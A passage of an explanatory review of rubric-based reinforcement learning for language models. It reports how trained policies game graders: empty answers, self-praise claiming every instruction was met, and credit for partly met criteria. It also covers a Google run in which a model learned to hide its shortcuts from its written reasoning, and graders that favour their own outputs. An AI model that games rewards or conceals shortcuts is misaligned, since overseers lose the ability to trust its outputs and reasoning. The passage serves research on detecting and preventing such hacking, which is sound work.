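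The experts judged the trained model's plans better at meeting the requirements in 77.1% of comparisons and more thorough in 72.5%. But they preferred its plans in only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, because the plans had become more complicated. The grader missed this problem. During training it rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model used for checking, rated them as less and less cost-efficient.

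The overall score from Claude also stopped keeping pace with the grader's after about 120 steps, so Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100. A stronger grader can thus help choose a checkpoint, even if it is too expensive to score every response in training.

The human study had no baseline trained on another reward, so it shows that the training helped but not that rubrics were the best way to do it. To compare the parts of the reward, Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in separate runs and used Claude to score the results. The untrained model met 12.0% of the criteria. Training raised this to 29.7% with the full reward, 20.9% with only the general guidelines and 19.8% with only the goal-specific criteria. But Claude's score counted both parts, which put policies trained on only one at a disadvantage.

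Other rewards can also account for part of a gain. The search agent DR Tulu received a separate reward for its citations. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650 and switched off the citation reward in one branch. By step 1,300, the branch without it averaged 61.2 across the benchmarks, and the other averaged 60.6. The later gains therefore didn't require the citation reward, although both branches had trained with it up to the split.

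### Gains on measures without a rubric

Bhattarai and colleagues reported the largest gain on a rubric measure. They used scientific and technical documents from a US government collection to create roughly 100,000 questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the source passage. The policy's score on new questions rose from 26.1% before GRPO training to 71.7% after it.

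The grader used in training also scored the test, and no human checked its judgments. Each criterion also had a list of expected keywords, so a policy might have raised its score partly by using more technical terms. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out reward hacking specific to this grader.

They therefore also tested the policy on four benchmarks with known answers. It gained 0.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 2.8 on MATH, which is harder. It gained 8.7 points on the main GPQA set and 8.1 on its GPQA-Diamond subset, but the untrained model had scored about 25% on both, which is what guessing among four options would produce. A model can score that low because it doesn't know the science or because it doesn't give its answer in the expected form, and training could fix either problem. The figures come from one training run.

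Instruction following allows a closer comparison because both kinds of grader can check some instructions. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on rubrics that list what the user asked for, such as five to eight hikes in order of length. Their grader was another copy of Maverick, fine-tuned on human verdicts. The fine-tuning raised the grader's agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement.

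Experts wrote the test's 1,645 prompts and their rubrics, and o3-mini graded the responses. The share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The grader was not the one used in training, which makes this result more credible. The score on IFEval barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a much smaller experiment with 402 of the same expert-written prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 50 steps with Gemini-3-Flash as the grader, and the grading cost about $12. The average rubric score on 81 prompts held out from training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Responses became a third shorter, so the policy didn't earn the extra points by writing more. But Rao and Callison-Burch reported the best of ten versions of the policy that they had tested on those 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain. With new responses and GPT-5.4-mini as the grader,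 the gain shrank to 0.023 and could have been due to chance.

The table compares the two kinds of evidence within each study. Each figure compares a trained model with its untrained version, except those from Gunjal and colleagues, which use a model trained on holistic scores as the baseline.

| Study | Rubric measure | Measure without a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench: up to 31% higher | GPQA-Diamond: up to 7% higher |
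| Viswanathan and colleagues | FollowBench: 71.4 to 75.3 | IFEval: 77.3 to 78.6 |
| Goel and colleagues | Criteria met, according to experts: 73.8% to 79.8% | Experts preferred the trained model in 70% of comparisons |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | New questions: 26.1% to 71.7% | MATH: 50.1 to 52.9; GPQA-Diamond: 24.2 to 32.3 |
| He and colleagues | AdvancedIF: 51.4 to 58.1 | IFEval: 89.9 to 90.0 |
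| Rao and Callison-Burch | Held-out prompts: 0.756 to 0.795 | IFEval: no significant gain |

No study found that models improved on rubrics but got clearly worse on the other measure. But all three studies that used IFEval found gains close to zero on it. Viswanathan and colleagues note that their IFEval scores varied from run to run, so even their 1.3-point gain may be partly noise.

IFEval may also be a poor place to look for improvement. Llama 4 Maverick already followed about 90% of its instructions before training, and IFEval scores replies with a program, which can count words but can't check whether a reply respects something the user said six messages earlier. A small gain on IFEval therefore doesn't rule out a real improvement on the requests that need a grader. Other tests give more reason for doubt. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders without a rubric can even prefer the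 untrained model, as a later section explains.

### Would imitating good answers work as well?

A simpler way to use expert answers is to train the policy to reproduce them. In several of these studies, this worked less well than training on rubric scores, and sometimes it made the model worse. Goel and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 3.4% after imitating model-written summaries of the published plans. It copied the summaries' style, even their opening word, but began to miss explicit requirements. The summaries were vague and met 24.1% of the criteria.

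Bhattarai and colleagues had more success with imitation, which raised their model's rubric score from 26.1% to 41.8%, still far below the 71.7% they reached with GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues found an exception when they started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Imitating chatbot conversations brought it to 55.8% on FollowBench's strict measure, compared with 51.7% for training with checklists. A model that rarely produces a good response gives the grader little to reward, so it may need examples first.

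### Compared with a binary reward

The cleanest comparison comes from He and colleagues, who kept the rubrics and the grader the same and changed only how they turned the grader's verdicts into a reward. Their standard reward was 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. They also tried the share of criteria met, and the average of the two. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6 for the one trained on the share of criteria met. They report 55.7 for the averaged reward, but the three category scores behind that figure have a mean of only 52.8.

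The binary reward did better on this test, but the test favoured it by counting a response as successful only if it met every criterion. The policy trained on partial credit may have met more criteria in total while producing fewer responses that met all of them, as in the FizzBuzz experiment. The conditions also favoured the binary reward, because the untrained model already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts. If the training prompts were similar, most groups of responses would have included both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. He et al. add that partial credit may let more of the grader's mistakes into the reward.

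Two of the category scores may have been swapped. With partial credit, the policy scored 49.8 on single prompts with many instructions and 64.4 on long conversations, but every other model in the paper did better on the single prompts. A swap wouldn't change the average, but these two scores aren't reliable evidence that partial credit suits long conversations.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, reached the opposite result on questions with known answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 questions from several subjects. Their rubrics had factual criteria, which check intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which check the reasoning. A response that met all the factual criteria got the full reward, even if its reasoning differed from the rubric's. Any other response got a reward equal to the weighted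 share of criteria it met.

This reward led to the highest average score on 14 benchmarks, ahead of both a binary check of the final answer and a holistic score. The benchmarks have known answers, so the gain isn't limited to rubric scores. But the binary reward came from Math-Verify, a program designed for mathematical answers, while some training questions concerned finance or the social sciences. It may have rejected correct answers that Qwen3-32B, which graded the rubrics, would have accepted. Bi and colleagues also report larger gains over the binary reward, including 7.0% in mathematics and 8.4% in chemistry, but for a fuller method in which the policy also revises its best response to meet the criteria it failed.

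In mathematics, a rubric can catch a correct answer that the model didn't derive. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a model that had to find a pair of functions satisfying an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the right one without deriving it. They call such jumps *miracle steps* and suspect that the model often remembers the answer from its earlier training. When they made the model answer without showing its work, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning.

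A binary reward for the final answer reinforces miracle steps, which are unsupported jumps in a solution. Mang and colleagues scored each whole solution against a rubric for its problem, with penalties for unsupported steps. Miracle steps were 71% less common than under the binary reward. They also gave the model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the AIME 2024 competition. A problem counted as solved only if some attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The share of problems solved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

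The ordinary pass rate, which ignores the reasoning, was higher than the verified pass rate by 31.2 points with the binary reward and 21.3 points with the rubric. If those gaps also refer to 1,024 attempts, the ordinary pass rate was about 58% with the binary reward and 84% with the rubric. The rubric-trained model would then have found more correct answers as well as better arguments for them.

These results may differ because the binary rewards checked different things. Bi and colleagues and Mang and colleagues compared a rubric with a check of the final answer alone, so their rubrics gave the policy information that the binary reward lacked. In the study by He and colleagues, the binary reward already included every criterion, and partial credit did worse. Checking more of a response can therefore help, even if adding up the verdicts to give partial credit doesn't.

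### Use by model developers

Several AI companies have published experiments of this kind. The studies by He et al. and Goel et al. were done at Meta, and part of the checklist research took place at Apple. OpenAI combined a grader's answers to yes-or-no questions about safety into a reward in 2024, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on a grader's scores for proofs. According to Goel et al., the team behind Kimi, a family of Chinese language models, also used prompt-specific rubrics to train models to write. These examples show that developers are interested in the method, but they don't show how much it contributes to the assistants they release.

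## How do models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes?

Researchers usually measure a grader's error rate on responses from a model that has never trained against that grader, but training changes the responses. Suppose 1 response in 100 contains a vague phrase that the grader mistakes for a required explanation, and the grader makes no other errors, so it grades 99% of responses correctly. Responses with the phrase score higher than they should, so training makes the phrase more likely. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.2, about half of all responses contain it after 25 rounds, and about 99% after 50. By then the grader misgrades almost every response, even though the grader itself has not changed.

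When a grader wrongly rejects some wording, the policy learns to avoid it. These errors therefore become rarer, but the policy may lose a good way of answering. Random errors mostly slow learning, because no particular wording can reliably earn credit from them.

The pattern predates rubric rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against those imperfect copies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold score first rises and then declines as the policy moves away from its starting point. Larger policies scored better overall, but the gap between the copy's score and the gold score was about the same as for smaller ones. A KL penalty, which is meant to keep the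 policy close to its starting point, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

### Empty answers and self-praise

Some policies exploit graders in ways that anyone reading the responses would notice. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy whose answers shrank during training to short phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded them. Many strong graders made the same mistake, some of them even for a single punctuation mark, and even when they had a reference answer to compare with.

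He and colleagues saw something similar early in their work on instruction following. Their policy began claiming in its responses that it had followed every instruction perfectly, and the grader gave it credit for instructions it had not followed.

The binary reward used by He and colleagues did not protect against self-praise, because the weakness came from using a model as the judge. Self-praise has no effect on a program that only compares a final answer with the known solution.

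### Measuring exploitation during training

Most exploitation is harder to see than this, because the response does contain something relevant to the criterion. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they ran the same training twice, changing only the grader from a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) to a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of the same three frontier models as in their comparison of graders judged responses to 300 test prompts. The panel's verdicts were not used in the reward.

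Because the panel used the same rubrics and the same formula as the training grader, any gap between their scores had to come from the verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy, meaning those that the training grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

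If the grader newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and every panel member rejects criteria worth 8 of that, the rate is 40%. Criteria that the untrained policy already met don't count, so the rate reflects what the policy is currently learning.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
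| HealthBench score before training | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two thirds of the apparent new gains were ones that no panel member would confirm. That rate can rise because false gains multiply or because real gains become rarer, but here the policy also got worse. The panel's score for its medical responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave them kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded with physicians' rubrics, peaked at about the same time as the panel's score.

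Training against the weak grader was still better than no training. The policy kept about four fifths of its HealthBench gain and lost the rest because training continued too long.

Larger policies did not avoid the problem, which matches what Gao and colleagues found for reward models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored the larger models higher overall. All of these runs used a small KL penalty.

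Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. But the panel can be wrong too, so some of the 15–21% that remained with the strong grader may be the panel's errors. They also did only one training run for each combination of field and grader.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with newer policies and a different reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also trained on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so the two studies are not fully independent. After 600 steps of medical training, GPT-4o-mini credited Qwen3-8B with 88% of the criteria on a hard subset of HealthBench. Claude rejected nearly half of those credits. GPT-4o-mini made the opposite error, withholding credit that Claude would have given, in only 2.5% of verdicts. On the untrained model's responses in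 the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same grader's two error rates were much closer, at 10.3% and 6.8%. The prompts and reference differ, but we would expect this contrast if training increases wrongly given credit and reduces wrongly withheld credit.

### Three ways to earn credit for nothing

To find out what the graders were missing, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations, then explained in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, why the training grader had failed. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups of similar size.

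**Partly met compound criteria (36%).** The grader passes a response that meets only part of a criterion, which the grading instructions explicitly forbade. An example would be passing a response to the red-foot question that mentions only gravity when the criterion also requires circulatory changes after surgery.

**Implied content counted as stated (35%).** The grader credits the response with content it doesn't state. In the bicarbonate example, a lenient grader makes this mistake by accepting a general call for caution as the missing explanation of the partial dose.

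**Loose topical matching (29%).** The response is about the right subject but doesn't make the required claim. For example, one criterion requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A loose grader could accept a response that says only that blood volume changes during pregnancy.

All three kinds of mistake let the policy earn points for answers that come close to meeting a criterion but don't meet it. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share for both graders and in both fields, and those shares barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this suggests the weaknesses are common to rubric grading in general. Almost a third of the wrongly awarded points came from criteria that require two things at once, which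 is another reason for each criterion to test only one thing.

### A stopping signal that needs no grader

If a policy improves and then declines, the simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. The training reward can't be used to find the peak. In the weak-grader runs, the reward was still at or near its highest value at the last checkpoint. The panel can locate the peak, but this requires three frontier models to judge every criterion at every checkpoint.

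Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint they

1. put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts;
2. compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those responses with the rubric in view;
3. compute it again for the same responses with only the prompt in view;
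4. subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy, given only the question, already tends to write what it would write if it were also given the rubric. The comparison makes sense because the policy is good at following a rubric when given one. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 from the panel with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it.

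The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and always reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. It kept closing until the end of training with the strong grader, but stalled or reversed midway with the weak one. In the weak-grader medical runs at three model sizes, stopping where the gap was best lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training reward was highest.

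Those last figures also show that stopping late did little harm in these runs. The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out. A later section covers those faults.

### Planting a mistake on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a grader's quirks the policy is exploiting, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both observable by adding a known bias to the reward:

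reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The feature was either particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a set format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, instruction following and health advice, and tracked the ordinary score and the bonus separately. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the bonus had opened a visible gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

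The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The settings differed most in how long this took. For each setting, Wang and colleagues took the responses from the first 60 steps and divided the odds that a good response had the feature by the odds that a poor one did. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Hacking began at step |
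| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy found a bias sooner when good responses already tended to have the feature, presumably because training for quality also reinforced the feature. Although there were only six runs, the large differences between them imply that a short test run can miss a serious weakness in the grader. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear, and it did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

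Once hacking had begun, its pace depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. Self-praise, blessings and particular words spread quickly, while the set format spread slowly. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the set format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on the pace.

The planted bonus is more regular than a real grader's mistakes, since it adds the same amount to the reward every time. The two settings without hacking also show that a policy may not exploit a weakness. Wang and colleagues suspect the feature was so rare in those tasks that the policy rarely encountered it.

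They also tried to detect hacking from training logs alone, without access to the separate bonus. A language-model agent that compared early and late responses found the start of hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of the starting step all fell inside or close to the reference range, missing it by a total of 11 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. A reader who sees only one step may take a self-congratulating last sentence for a matter of style, but comparison with responses from 200 steps earlier shows that almost none of them had one.

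### Predicting which mistake comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put the same idea into a formula and tested it on mistakes that graders really make. A policy can be rewarded for a flawed kind of answer only if it writes one and the grader accepts it. They therefore define a flaw's *exposure* as

(responses per training step) × (share of the policy's responses with the flaw) × (share of those the grader accepts)

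Suppose the policy generates 256 responses per training step. A flaw that appears in 0.3% of responses and that the grader accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. A second flaw that appears in 4% of responses and that the grader accepts 40% of the time is rewarded about 4 times per step. Lyu and colleagues predict that the policy will exploit the second flaw first, although the first would rank as more serious in a test of the grader alone.

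Lyu and colleagues used graders that compared answers to maths problems with a reference and marked them right or wrong. The 14 kinds of flaw included meaningless symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and text posing as instructions to the grader. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such flaws on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the researchers mixed each flaw into a short round of fine-tuning at rates from 0.3% to 4%. They measured the exposures and recorded their predictions before training.

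Policies exploited the grader in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, measured in rewarded responses per step. That flaw was the one the grader accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In the main runs, policies did not learn to exploit any flaw with an exposure below 1.92. Six further runs had just two flaws each, chosen so that the flaw with the higher exposure ranked lower on a single factor. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit in all six.

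All the exploitation happened on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted response, even a wrongly accepted one, a larger advantage when fewer of the responses it is compared with are accepted. On hard problems, the vulnerable graders initially accepted about a fifth of all responses, so an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

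The results also cast doubt on choosing a grader by its accuracy. One grader in the study, a fine-tuned version of another, was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs but the original in only one. The fine-tuned grader accepted meaningless symbols and empty openers much more often, but these almost never appear in a test on ordinary answers.

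The experiment used one small policy and flaws that the researchers had added, and the policies without added flaws exploited nothing within 300 steps. Exploitation probably starts more easily under rubric grading. Models often write half-complete explanations and vague references to the right topic, so the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues describe should have a high exposure from the start. That would explain why their exploitation rate was already 39% at the first measurement, without any planted flaws.

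### Better graders and extra criteria

Using a stronger grader helped most in the studies described here. In medicine, it cut the final exploitation rate from 65% to about 20%, and the trained model scored almost four points higher on HealthBench. But the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, and it has to judge every response.

A generally capable grader can still be vulnerable to a particular trick, though. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one meaningless symbol as a correct answer on 85% of problems. The half-billion-parameter xVerify, built only for checking answers, accepted each of the 14 flaws on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues made graders of 7 and 32 billion parameters more robust by fine-tuning them on examples of empty openers. He and colleagues report that their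 fine-tuned grader was harder to exploit than the original, but they give examples instead of a rate.

Another way to stop an exploit is to forbid it in the rubric. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. The first required the response to be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the second required it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They write that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that self-praise and overlong responses returned when they left the criteria out, but they too give no figures. Their reward also made the new criteria unusually powerful, because failing either one reduced it to 0. In a weighted average over 30 criteria, failing the one against self-praise would lower a response's score by only about 3%, and the self-praise could easily gain more than that on other criteria.

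A policy can still use other tricks when one is forbidden. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one of the flaws. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different flaw instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues tried to make all tricks for exploiting the grader less reliable at once. At every training step, their method drops a new random selection of 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses to the prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because scores from different sets of criteria could not be compared. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

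On average, dropout shrinks the lead a response gains from a trick in the same proportion as any other lead. Before GRPO standardises the scores, leaving out a share f of the criteria multiplies every response's expected lead over its group by 1 − f. But dropout makes some leads vary more than others from step to step. Suppose one response leads its group by 1 point because of a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A response that is better in many ways therefore gives a steadier signal than one that relies on a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

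The table gives the average score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way. Medical policies were tested on the hard HealthBench prompts, and scientific policies were tested on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics.

| Policy and field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
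| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score, and it raised science scores by 2 to 7 points. The medical gains are harder to trust because none in the table is larger than the difference between two runs of the same setup. Yang and colleagues repeated a run in only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1.

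Even in the best result, dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and had lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a far better model than running dropout to the end, so a team with a reliable signal for when to stop would gain much less from dropout than a team without one. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained at each step.

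Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward one trick, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings, but the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. It scored slightly lower than the other run.

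Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that currently separate the responses best. With Qwen3-8B in medicine, it scored 27.0, below the 28.2 for an unchanged rubric. A criterion may separate responses well because the model has just learned to exploit it in some of them.

### Punishing what the model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes mention in it that they are taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

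The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

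In Google's case, the model was penalised for mentioning shortcuts, and it learned to mention fewer. The case did not involve a rubric, but the mechanism is the same as in the rest of this section. Google now cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, because developers rely on that text to notice cheating.

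## Do graders favour their own writing?

Besides the content-related mistakes in the previous section, graders make mistakes that depend on which model wrote the response. A grader shows *self-preference* when it gives its own responses, or those of its model family, more credit than they deserve. Some graders do this, a few strongly, while others grade their own family more harshly than other models.

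A grader may rate its own answers highly because it is biased towards them, because they are better, or because it is lenient with every model. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know which criteria each answer actually met.

### Counting only the failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, began with criteria that a program can check. Twelve models from five families answered the same prompts, and each model then graded all twelve sets of answers. For each grader, Pombal and colleagues calculated

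(share of its own failed criteria that it marks as met) / (average share of other families' failed criteria that it marks as met)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The formula ignores the criteria a model met, so failing fewer criteria doesn't give a good model an advantage. General leniency raises both shares, so its effect on the ratio mostly cancels out.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1. Most ratios were close to 1, and only those of Qwen3-235B (1.30) and Gemma 3 27B (1.08) clearly differed from it. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed 7 of them, which is too few to rule out chance.

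The second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, produced much larger differences. Its criteria were 5,685 hidden tests for 177 programming problems, and the grader had to judge whether a program would pass each test. The table shows seven of the twelve graders, along with their ratios on HealthBench.

| Grader | Own failed tests marked as passed | Other families' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio on code | Ratio on HealthBench |
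| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and also had by far the highest ratio. Pombal and colleagues conclude that graders can be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output is their own. That figure fits GPT-5 on HealthBench but greatly understates the result on code.

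GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot, since a strong programmer makes subtler mistakes. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that the twelve graders found about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 at three levels of difficulty, and fell to 0 only for the programs that were easiest to judge. When they compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12. Difficulty therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

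The rest may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it will probably misread the problem in the same way when it grades the program. Results for a related model, GPT-OSS-120B, are consistent with this. When GPT-5's code failed a test, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly marked it as passing about nine times as often as it did for code from unrelated models, an even higher ratio than for its own code.

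### Medical answers and the worst criteria

No program can check HealthBench's medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five graders, one from each model family, as the reference. The majority verdict probably hides some self-preference, because each grader's own family has a vote. When they removed that vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

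They also measured the effect on the final scores, after correcting for how lenient each grader was overall. Seven graders overrated themselves and five underrated themselves. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Either amount could change a model's place in a ranking. But six other graders also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference doesn't explain the whole 11-point error. A weak model fails more criteria, which gives inaccurate graders more chances to award it undeserved credit.

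Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 212,000 verdicts to estimate how much the type of criterion affects self-preference, measured as the increase in the odds of undeserved credit when a grader judges its own answers. The effect was largest for criteria with HealthBench's "communication" label, at 6.5 times the effect for criteria with no such label, but the plausible range is 1.1 to 38. The figure was about 2.1 for both emergency referrals and global health, and 1.5 for complex responses. Criteria that describe faults raised self-preference by a factor of only 1.08.

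The result for communication needs particular caution, because HealthBench separately marks the criteria that test communication quality, and that marking made no clear difference. The result for emergency referrals matters more in practice, since a grader that gives undeserved credit there could overlook a response's failure to send someone to hospital.

Rubrics reduce self-preference compared with asking a grader to choose the better of two responses, and on IFEval the difference was large. But judging each criterion separately did not clearly reduce self-preference compared with asking for one overall score, and it produced slightly more than judging all the criteria in one call.

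### Recognition and familiarity

Pombal and colleagues tested two explanations from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had found that models favour their own text more when they are better at recognising it. Wataoka and colleagues had suggested that graders prefer familiar wording, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text's words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so a preference for familiar wording would look like self-preference.

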